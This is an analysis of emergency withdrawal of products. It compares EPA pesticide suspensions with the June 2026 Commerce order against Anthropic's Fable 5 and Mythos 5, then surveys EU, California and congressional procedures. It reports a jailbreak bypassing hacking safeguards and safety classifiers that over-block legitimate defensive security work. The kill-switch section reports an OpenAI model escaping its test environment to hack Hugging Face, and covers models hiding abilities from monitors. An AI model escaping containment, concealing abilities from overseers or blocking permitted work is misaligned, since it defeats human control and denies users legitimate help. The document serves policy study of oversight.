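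FIFRA lets a court pause an emergency suspension or leave it in place, and the appeals court held that the trial judge could not write a milder version with his own conditions. It sent the case back for him to choose between the two. In June 1988 EPA issued a final order that cancelled dinoseb but let growers use up existing stocks under restrictions.

### DCPA: an emergency eleven years in the making

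DCPA, sold as Dacthal, was a weedkiller used on broccoli, cabbage and onions. In 2013 EPA told its only manufacturer, AMVAC, to supply more than 20 studies. A thyroid study due in January 2016 arrived in August 2022, after EPA had threatened to suspend the product for missing data. It showed that DCPA lowered thyroid hormones in fetal rats at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram a day, while a dose ten times as high had no adverse thyroid effect on their mothers. EPA estimated that some people who handled the product absorbed up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In humans, low fetal thyroid hormone can impair brain development for life, and a pregnant worker would have had no symptoms to warn her.

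AMVAC made a series of concessions starting in July 2023. It gave up the use of DCPA on turf, proposed buffer zones and agreed to limit spraying to narrow bands along the rows. By May 2024 its proposals would have dealt with the risk to neighbours and to people who enter sprayed fields. The remaining risk was to the workers who mix, load and apply the product. EPA wanted their exposure to be at least 100 times below the dose that had done no harm in rats. A daily limit on how much each worker handled would have brought the margin to 98. EPA rejected the limit as unenforceable because nobody would track how much each worker handled. AMVAC had also stopped selling DCPA in April 2024, but EPA had no power to prevent it from resuming sales, and growers still had stock.

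The Administrator, Michael Regan, signed the emergency order on 2 August 2024. Unlike the 1974 order on aldrin and dieldrin, it also banned the use of existing stocks. In keeping with *Love v. Thomas*, EPA assessed the pesticide's benefits crop by crop. It admitted that growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to a fifth of their gross revenue. Growers of directly seeded broccoli faced costs of about $40 an acre if they could hire people to weed by hand, and over $700 if they could not.

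AMVAC gave up its remaining registrations, and EPA announced the final cancellation on 22 October, 81 days after the order (EPA, 2024). No court therefore had to decide whether this was an emergency. EPA had held the thyroid study for two years, which would have made the emergency awkward to defend. It argued that growers sprayed DCPA all year round, so every month of further procedure meant more exposure.

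### Why EPA seldom suspends first

Section 6(c) lets EPA act on evidence that would not yet settle the case, but the order is provisional. The registrant can force a hearing within days, and an emergency order expires unless the agency opens a full case within 90 days. Under each test, EPA measures the harm over the length of the procedure it wants to avoid waiting for. This approach would work well for AI models, but the time limits would not. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer version 84 days after releasing it, so under a 90-day limit an agency could keep such a model offline for its entire time as the company's latest without ever opening a case.

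Emergency suspension has been hard for EPA to use because the required findings are in tension. EPA must show that it weighed the pesticide's benefits with some care, and also that it could not wait four months for a hearing. With dinoseb, it rushed the weighing of benefits and lost in court. With DCPA, it weighed them carefully, but by then the emergency was no longer new. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), calls this a heightened burden and expects intense litigation if EPA tries another emergency suspension.

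The deadlines add to the difficulty. EPA may have to defend an emergency order at a hearing five days after the registrant asks for one, and must be ready to begin the cancellation case within 90 days. It therefore needs much of its evidence before it acts. EPA (2024) says that suspension and cancellation take considerable staff and time, and that a contested cancellation can take years.

Suspension also burdens users, who lose a product in mid-season and may have to pay to dispose of their remaining stock. The government may have to compensate some holders of stock. Farmers also have allies in Congress. Environmental Law Reporter's *EPA Delays Ban on Cancer-Producing Pesticide Dieldrin* (1974) attributed EPA's hesitation over dieldrin to politics, and pointed to Jamie Whitten, the Mississippi congressman whose subcommittee reviewed the agency's budget every year. Train still gave notice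 of the suspension in August 1974.

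## Emergency withdrawal of an AI model: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use three days after their release by sending a private letter to one company. This was in effect an emergency suspension, because the ban came before any argument over it. But the department acted under export law, which sets none of the deadlines that EPA must meet after it orders such a suspension.

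### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the general public, with classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

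Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a newer dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

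On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened early on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

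Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not permanent residents. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. People do not state their nationality when they open an account, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone.

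Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, counts 18 days offline.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

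David Sacks, a presidential adviser who used to run AI policy at the White House, gave the administration's account on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He said a partner that both sides trusted had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the bypass. He denied any link with the earlier disputes. He also said it was inconsistent for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon to put its consumer product ahead of safety.

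Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by pausing access. A senior official claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

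Anthropic said the bypass was narrow because it had exposed only software flaws that weaker public models could also find. It complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would stop all new releases.

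Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down before Lutnick sent the letter, and that it stayed up. They disagree about whether the request was reasonable. In 90 minutes Anthropic could have paused the model, but it could not have trained and tested a new safeguard, which took until the end of June, so "fix it or pull it" was in effect a demand to pull it. A short pause would have been a modest request if the officials had presented their evidence with the demand, but Anthropic says they did not.

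Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. Sacks wrote about the jailbreak. Someone familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick gave a third reason, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. All three could be true, but a better safeguard on Fable 5 would mainly address the jailbreak.

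### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within Commerce, can restrict an item by changing its published regulations, or it can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the instrument was familiar but the breadth of this use was unprecedented.

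Lutnick cited two provisions. Under 15 CFR 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It then reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Under 50 USC 4817(b)(1), the Commerce Department can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, for example by informing a person that they need a licence.

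Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered the citizens of every foreign country. Section 4817 is not limited to particular countries, but according to the text on FindLaw, it applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. According to S&P Global (2026), he reasoned that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters. That answer is reasonable under section 744.22 but weaker under section 4817, where the interagency process comes before any control. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and attributed it to "our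 evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which is also part of Commerce.

A more basic dispute is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Fable 5 users receive answers, while the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has distinguished potential access to a technology from its release, and has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote access to software the same way. They were still on the bureau's website in late June, according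 to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce has two possible answers. One is that access might amount to a slow release of the technology through distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

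The other answer is that the model's replies are the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. This could justify controlling those replies, but it could justify banning all foreign use only if the filters that block them did not work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked.

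Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, before Lutnick's letter was public. The letter weakened the government's case because Lutnick restricted the models themselves without naming any controlled item that their replies would help to build. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". A customer sued on 23 June, though export law bars courts from reviewing most such decisions.

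On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and who had prepared the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. Several questions were about what Anthropic had to do to restore access to its models, how long a decision would take, and who would make it. The members requested answers by 26 June.

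### The order beside an emergency pesticide suspension

Anthropic had more warning than a pesticide registrant may get. More than four hours passed between the call that Anthropic's source described and the letter, while EPA can issue an emergency suspension without telling the company first. The larger differences are in what the agency must find and what it owes the company afterwards.

| | Emergency suspension under FIFRA | The June order |
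| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing; EPA must weigh the benefits of use | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in listed countries; no duty under that rule to weigh benefits |
| Reasons | EPA sets out the evidence for its findings | Lutnick stated the risk but did not say which military-intelligence use the models enabled |
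| Hearing | Within days, if the registrant asks for one | None; the company can apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Expiry | After 90 days, unless EPA has opened a cancellation case | None; the order lasts until BIS revises or rescinds it |
| Publicity | EPA publishes the order | Private letter; Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg published the text |

EPA lost the dinoseb case because it had neglected growers in the Northwest. Commerce had no duty to weigh benefits, so it did not have to consider the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software, or whether banning two models would achieve much if other models could do the same work. Section 4817 does require the government to consider how controls affect development at home and whether they limit the technology's spread abroad, but as part of the interagency process, which Kessler considered unnecessary.

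EPA announced its 2024 ban on DCPA four days after signing it, whereas Lutnick's letter became public when Bloomberg published it, also after four days. EPA's order gave the doses, the safety margin and the expected losses for each crop, so the manufacturer could see what it would have to disprove, while Anthropic had to find that out in negotiation. The letter's duration clause also became public through the press. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

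EPA's dinoseb order applied to the pesticide no matter who held the registration, while Lutnick's order named two models from one company. An administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that other laboratories also offer models with advanced cyber abilities and that the government should treat like cases alike. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether other models met it.

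The informal route was probably faster than a hearing would have been. Commerce withdrew its order in 18 days, while EPA allows about four months for suspension proceedings. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to negotiate. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it could send senior engineers to Washington within two days, and its chief executive and Lutnick were due at the same G7 summit. A small developer would have had little recourse beyond the licence application.

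### The case for acting first

Some export lawyers think the order was sound. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials who believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous cyber abilities should stop access at once and settle the technical merits later. The harm is also hard to undo, since an attacker who has used a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline. Anthropic had insisted that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, so officials could hardly treat a reported safeguard failure as routine. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal theory, accepts that the public record offers a factual basis for BIS's concern.

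Officials have reasons for secrecy too. Explaining a bypass before the developer has closed it teaches people how to use it, and some of the evidence may be classified. A letter to one company also avoids months of rulemaking and still allows a more precise rule later.

These arguments support a fast and private first step, but they are much weaker reasons to deny a hearing for the whole 18 days. Under FIFRA, the ban takes effect at once and the hearing follows. Officials could have published their legal finding while keeping the technique secret, and the four House members had offered to receive a classified briefing.

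The urgency also depended on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

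Some critics objected to the procedure without defending Anthropic's judgement. Cato complained that nobody could have known the rule in advance, because the government had never applied export controls to the use of a model. R Street doubted that a ban by nationality would work even if a company could enforce it, because an American could still query the model and send the answers abroad. It also warned that foreign governments would now see reliance on American models as a risk. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau was allowing exports of high-end AI chips to China.

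The withdrawal order also fit poorly with the voluntary framework in an executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier. According to Fox Business's sources, the government had warned Anthropic that the launch would be the framework's first test. If so, the outcome made the framework look less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework.

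### Measures short of a shutdown

Commerce first imposed a measure that left both services without users, then moved through milder ones. Many milder measures are possible when a model is hosted.

One option is to limit the model to trusted users. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This removed the nationality problem, because Anthropic now had to check a user's organisation, which it already knew for an invitation-only model. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Glasswing, and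 the international ones had to wait. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Trusted access suits a product with a few hundred known customers. It could not have restored Fable 5 to the public, and the 26 June letter did not relax the controls on that model. Trusted access can also precede a general release. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved.

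For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in over 99 percent of cases. The company also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own testers thought well of the protection that officials had treated as broken. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked too much of their defensive work. An agency that orders a safeguard should therefore specify the behaviour to block and who will test the safeguard, and should measure how much legitimate work is lost.

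Falling back to an older model reduces that loss. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. It already did this at launch for some questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June, officials could have asked Anthropic to send every security-related request to Opus 4.8 and leave the rest of the service running. Jailbreaks could still have got through, because they disguise requests so that the classifier misses them. But Anthropic can set its classifiers to block more borderline requests, as it had done for Fable 5 before launch. Even with many false alarms, a few weeks of this filtering would have disrupted users less than a complete shutdown.

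Commerce could also have limited the order to the countries listed in section 744.22. This would have added little for China, where Anthropic already blocked access, and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. Closer monitoring is another option. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks, and an agency could require it to report its findings promptly. Monitoring catches misuse only after it starts, so it works best alongside a block.

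Any of these measures can carry a time limit, but the June order had none. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, so the officials controlled the timing. Mythos 5 came back for some users after 14 days and Fable 5 after 18. A two-week limit, renewable only with published findings, would have made Commerce justify the order publicly at about the time it was already ready to compromise. It would also have protected a developer whose talks had gone less well.

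### The terms on which access returned

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded that Anthropic had promised to find and deal with security risks, to cooperate with officials on standards and protocols for its existing models and later ones, and to report malicious activity. The letter did not specify what would fulfill these commitments.

Anthropic published more detailed promises of its own the same day. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign staff to help test both. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and show officials its threat reports before publication. It will provide computing power for government research and work towards a voluntary security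 standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Neither developers nor governments had such a scale in June.

Early government testing may prevent another withdrawal like the one on 12 June, since officials could object before anyone depends on the model, but only if they give weight to the testers' conclusions when a new report arrives. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved its release. Commerce still withdrew the model three days after launch.

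The 30 June letter allows Commerce to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers still cannot tell from them what would lead Commerce to impose a similar requirement.

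## Existing and proposed procedures for AI: the EU, California and Congress

The Commerce Department used export law in June because no American statute set out a procedure for withdrawing an AI model. The European Union has had such a statute since 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it against companies that make general-purpose models. California licenses driverless cars and has suspended and narrowed those licences. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed measures to stop dangerous models, but none had become law by late November.

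### The European route to a withdrawal

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The AI Act requires the provider to document the model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission supervises providers directly through its AI Office. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

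Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if it cannot tell from the provider's documents whether the model complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that run the model and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

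The EPA judges a pesticide mostly on studies its maker supplies, whereas the Commission could build much of its own case if it has people able to do the work. It may appoint outside experts, but must first check their ties to AI companies, including any contracts in at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert in writing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Commerce never specified what would fulfil Anthropic's commitments in June, but the Commission would at least have to identify which commitments it was making binding.

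Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a Commission request or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets a vaguer test for requesting a withdrawal than for requesting measures against a systemic risk, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality would still stop the Commission from withdrawing a model over a paperwork fault.

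### Safeguards for fines and for withdrawals

Almost all the procedural rights in the new Regulation belong to companies facing a fine. The Commission must send such a company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The March draft allowed 14 days, according to *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence.

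The company also receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, under terms that forbid them to share it with the company. Neither the company nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents. In June, such an arrangement would have let Anthropic's lawyers and experts test the government's evidence without making the jailbreak public.

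A provider has fewer procedural rights when the Commission asks it to withdraw a model than when it faces a fine. Article 94 of the AI Act gives it the rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers checks on products already on sale. The Commission must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the measure and allow at least ten working days for a response. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The 2019 regulation does not mention access to the case file. A provider could still claim access under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to see their own file, but it would have to argue for access that the AI Act grants automatically in fine cases.

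Withdrawals have weaker procedural safeguards than fines, but they should have stronger ones. For a large provider, losing the European market could easily cost more than a fine of 3 percent of turnover, and it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The safeguards probably differ because Article 101 required the Commission to write them for fines, and no article required the same for withdrawals.

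| | Request to withdraw (Article 93 of the Act) | Fine (Article 101 of the Act) | Interim order (Article 5(3) of the Regulation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | "Necessary and appropriate" | Intentional or negligent breach, including ignoring a request | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a prima facie infringement |
| Time to respond | At least 10 working days; afterwards if urgent | At least 21 days | Probably as for a withdrawal request |
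| Access to the file | No specific right | Yes, after the preliminary findings | No specific right |
| Expiry | None stated | Not applicable | None stated |

Companies that build on a model have a small role in the procedure. They can complain to the AI Office that the provider is breaking the rules. If a complaint leads to proceedings to impose a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before dropping the case. A company that wants the model to stay available has no equivalent right to be heard.

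### The interim power in Article 5(3)

Article 5(3) of the Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens fine proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach before the Commission has heard the full case.

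An interim order therefore has to rest on a breach of the law as well as a danger, whereas EPA can suspend a pesticide even if its maker has followed every rule. In practice the difference may be small for the most capable models, because their providers have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks, and a serious failure of a model's safeguards could itself look like a breach.

The Commission's authority to give itself this power is doubtful. Article 93 of the AI Act provides for requests, dialogue and commitments but does not mention interim orders. The Regulation cites two legal bases: Article 92(6), which lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers arrangements and safeguards for fine proceedings. Banning a model from the market before any proceedings have opened fits neither description well. The Regulation's preamble mentions only the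 Commission's ability to "request measures" before proceedings open. In the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, EU legislators expressly let the Commission order interim measures on a prima facie finding, and required each order to run for a specified period.

The Commission could cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the governing regulation did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Court allowed only temporary measures that were strictly necessary. A provider would answer that the Commission already had the power then to order companies to end an infringement, whereas under the AI Act it can only request action and fine providers that do not comply.

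Article 5(3) also lacks two safeguards that make a provisional ban tolerable, a time limit and a deadline for the Commission to open proceedings. Under FIFRA, an emergency suspension expires after 90 days if the agency has not opened proceedings. The penalty for disobeying an order is also unclear, because Article 101 expressly penalizes a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention orders under the Regulation.

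The Commission could avoid most of these problems by sending an urgent request under Article 93 and hearing the provider afterwards. Its power to fine the provider for refusing would then be beyond dispute.

The Commission does not appear to have published any decision under Articles 92, 93 or 101 between 2 August and early December 2026. It can request information and hold a structured dialogue without announcing either, so the absence of decisions is weak evidence of inaction. It does mean that no court has tested Article 5(3).

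### Finished AI products under Article 79

Article 79 makes national authorities responsible for finished AI systems. It matters most for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If an authority finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority can impose a provisional ban in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban counts as justified unless somebody objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides.

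This lets a national regulator act quickly against one product without affecting the underlying model, and the deadline for objections keeps a provisional ban from remaining unresolved for years. It does little to address a danger in the model itself, because dozens of other products may use the same model. EU legislators have also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so authorities will have few breaches to act on before then.

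### California's permits for driverless cars

A company needs a permit before it can run driverless cars on California's roads, which makes these permits the closest equivalent in AI to a pesticide registration. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The company must specify where and in what conditions its cars can drive, such as road types and speeds. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers.

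In August 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

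On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, mainly because it considered the cars unsafe for public use and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by showing officials video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play it in full, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had pointed out the dragging. The suspension had no fixed end, and the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement.

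Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so its engineers could keep working on the problem. The June order, by contrast, locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers. A provisional measure can still become permanent, especially for a company whose investors are losing patience. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

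California restricted Alphabet's Waymo more narrowly, barring its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to go around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

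According to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars are in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could restrict the cars without refuting that figure. It could treat their behavior at freeway closures as a specific fault and bar them from the roads where it occurred, much as EPA can cancel a pesticide's use on one crop. The state had to know only that the cars had behaved dangerously in a situation that would come up again.

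A robotaxi permit can be this precise because the company has to say in advance where its cars will drive, and anybody can see whether a car is on a freeway. A permit for an AI model could perhaps list the kinds of customer, how they access the model and the safeguards in force. Limits on particular uses would be harder to enforce. Regulators also need staff who understand the technology and continue to monitor it. California's regulators had worked with the robotaxi companies for years before they suspended any of them.

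The state may soon seek a similar power over models. On 18 November it published recommendations for the most advanced AI, which Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes. They include state safety standards, independent testing, proven methods for containing a model, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. The article criticises the summary of the recommendations for not explaining what counts as an emergency.

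### The voluntary American scheme

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Much of the order is about defending the government's own computers. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate AI cybersecurity work, which is voluntary for companies too, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

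Developers may share more in a voluntary review, because the agency cannot punish them for what it learns. But the scheme has no procedure for handling disagreements, and the disagreement over Fable 5 ended in an export letter.

### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment the week before and hacked Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that hack and to the June order, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law".

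The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. It would also direct officials to consider milder tools, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the required actions after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred.

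The bill covers a broad range of incidents, but only those that have already happened, and only outside structured testing. They include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a loss of control and a model hiding an ability or action from its monitors, with no minimum level of harm for either. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards before anyone was known to have used it for an attack, so their report would probably not have counted. OpenAI's model escaped during an internal evaluation, which the company's lawyers could argue was structured testing. The government would reply that a test stops being controlled once the model gets out. The bill therefore might not have covered either of the events its sponsors cite.

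The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this process, and the bill sets neither an expiry date nor conditions for lifting it. The company would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, a provision better than any in the other American proposals.

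The bill covers only companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Lieu said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more elaborate bill on the same day, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would require the largest developers to pay licensed outside reviewers to judge whether their precautions are adequate. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of an earlier,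 broader one, without the sections on the workforce and research.

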